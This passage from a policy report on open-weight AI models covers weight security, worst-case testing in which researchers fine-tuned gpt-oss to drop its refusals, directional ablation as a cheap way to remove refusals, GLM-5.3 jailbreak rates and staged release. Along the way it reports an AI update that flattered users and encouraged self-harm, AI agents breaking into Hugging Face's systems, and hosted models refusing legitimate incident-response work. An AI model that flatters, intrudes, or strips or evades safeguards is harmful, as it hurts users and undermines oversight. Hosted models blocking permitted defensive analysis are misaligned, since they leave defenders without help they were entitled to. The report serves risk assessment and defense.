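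Customer checks let a host offer a less restricted model to some people. According to Baptista and Chen, Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Monitoring can then catch misuse by customers who passed the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted on its service between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. The report can't show how much misuse the company failed to notice.

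All of these controls depend on keeping the weights private. To prevent theft, developers can limit who has access to the files, encrypt them, and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. At one megabyte per second, copying a 640-gigabyte file takes more than seven days, which gives the security team time to notice. An insider who can carry out a disk avoids the transfer limit.

### Estimating the worst case before release

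A developer who plans to publish weights should test what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, but few report doing so. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations and found such a test only for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker had technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

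Such a test should assume that refusals are gone. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer. The evaluator should therefore set the chance of compliance to 1 in the earlier formula for the chance of a useful answer, and measure how often the answers are correct.

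With its refusals removed, the model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and additional training barely improved its results on them. No version completed any of the realistic network exercises without hints.

Wallace and colleagues compared these results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and other open-weight models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. At least one of the other open-weight models already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss on most biology tests. The researchers didn't retrain those models for harm, so the comparison with them probably overstates how much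 gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

OpenAI was judging its own product, although the outside group SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

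Comparing a model only with those already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new release scores two points higher than the best existing model, each increase looks small, but ten releases raise the top score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

A small developer can't copy all of this but can take the first step. Directional ablation removes most refusals with little compute, and the developer can then test the edited model's abilities on questions with known answers. The test gives a lower limit on the worst case, because a well-funded attacker could also train the model to be more capable.

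### A release that tested the argument

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic, which published the tests, competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

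Anthropic had given only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build working attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the open model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The access limits gave defenders time to find and fix flaws, but by September anyone could download a model that scored nearly as well on this test.

Blanco also reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little evidence of the predicted harm. By October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That should lower estimates of the immediate danger somewhat. But a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company investigated and still didn't know which model had powered them.

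### Releasing in stages, and the rules afterwards

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers widen access gradually, for example by letting a small group test a model before publishing the weights. A developer can still change its plans during such a test. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after people found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

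According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Such a delay can help defenders prepare, but it doesn't limit what anyone can do with the model once the weights are released.

Other arrangements keep part of the model private. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. A user who edited the local layers would still need the server to get an answer, so the developer could refuse service. However, attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how large the hidden part has to be. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters.

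Rules on modifying models after release offer little protection against weight edits. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. In the European Union, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become legally responsible as its provider, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally apply this only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Directional ablation uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uses it to remove a model's refusals would normally stay far below the threshold. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the modification adds to the model's abilities.

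### What open release makes possible

Developers have to balance these risks against the benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues list faster innovation, wider access and independent safety research, and warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate power. Much of the evidence on directional ablation exists only because researchers could download models and examine their activations. Outsiders can also use this access to discover that a safeguard is weaker than its developer claims.

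Defenders sometimes need a model that a host can't restrict. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious files during an attack. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the incident is a concrete example of safeguards blocking legitimate work.

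The incident supports open weights more clearly than it supports removing every refusal, because the company doesn't say it used an edited model. Edited models have legitimate uses, including the research by Yoon and colleagues and by Carleo and colleagues. In 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Woodward accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted in the same article, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and points out that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

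Arditi, whose work made the weight edit widely known, suggests looking for a middle ground between a model its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions. In experiments by David and Gervais, fine-tuning on security tasks helped small models more than removing refusals did, which gives this idea some support. A model trained for security work may therefore serve a security team better than one that answers everything. Vetted access to a less restricted hosted model could meet some of the same needs, but a team that has to keep its data in-house, or can't wait for approval during an attack, still needs weights it can run itself.
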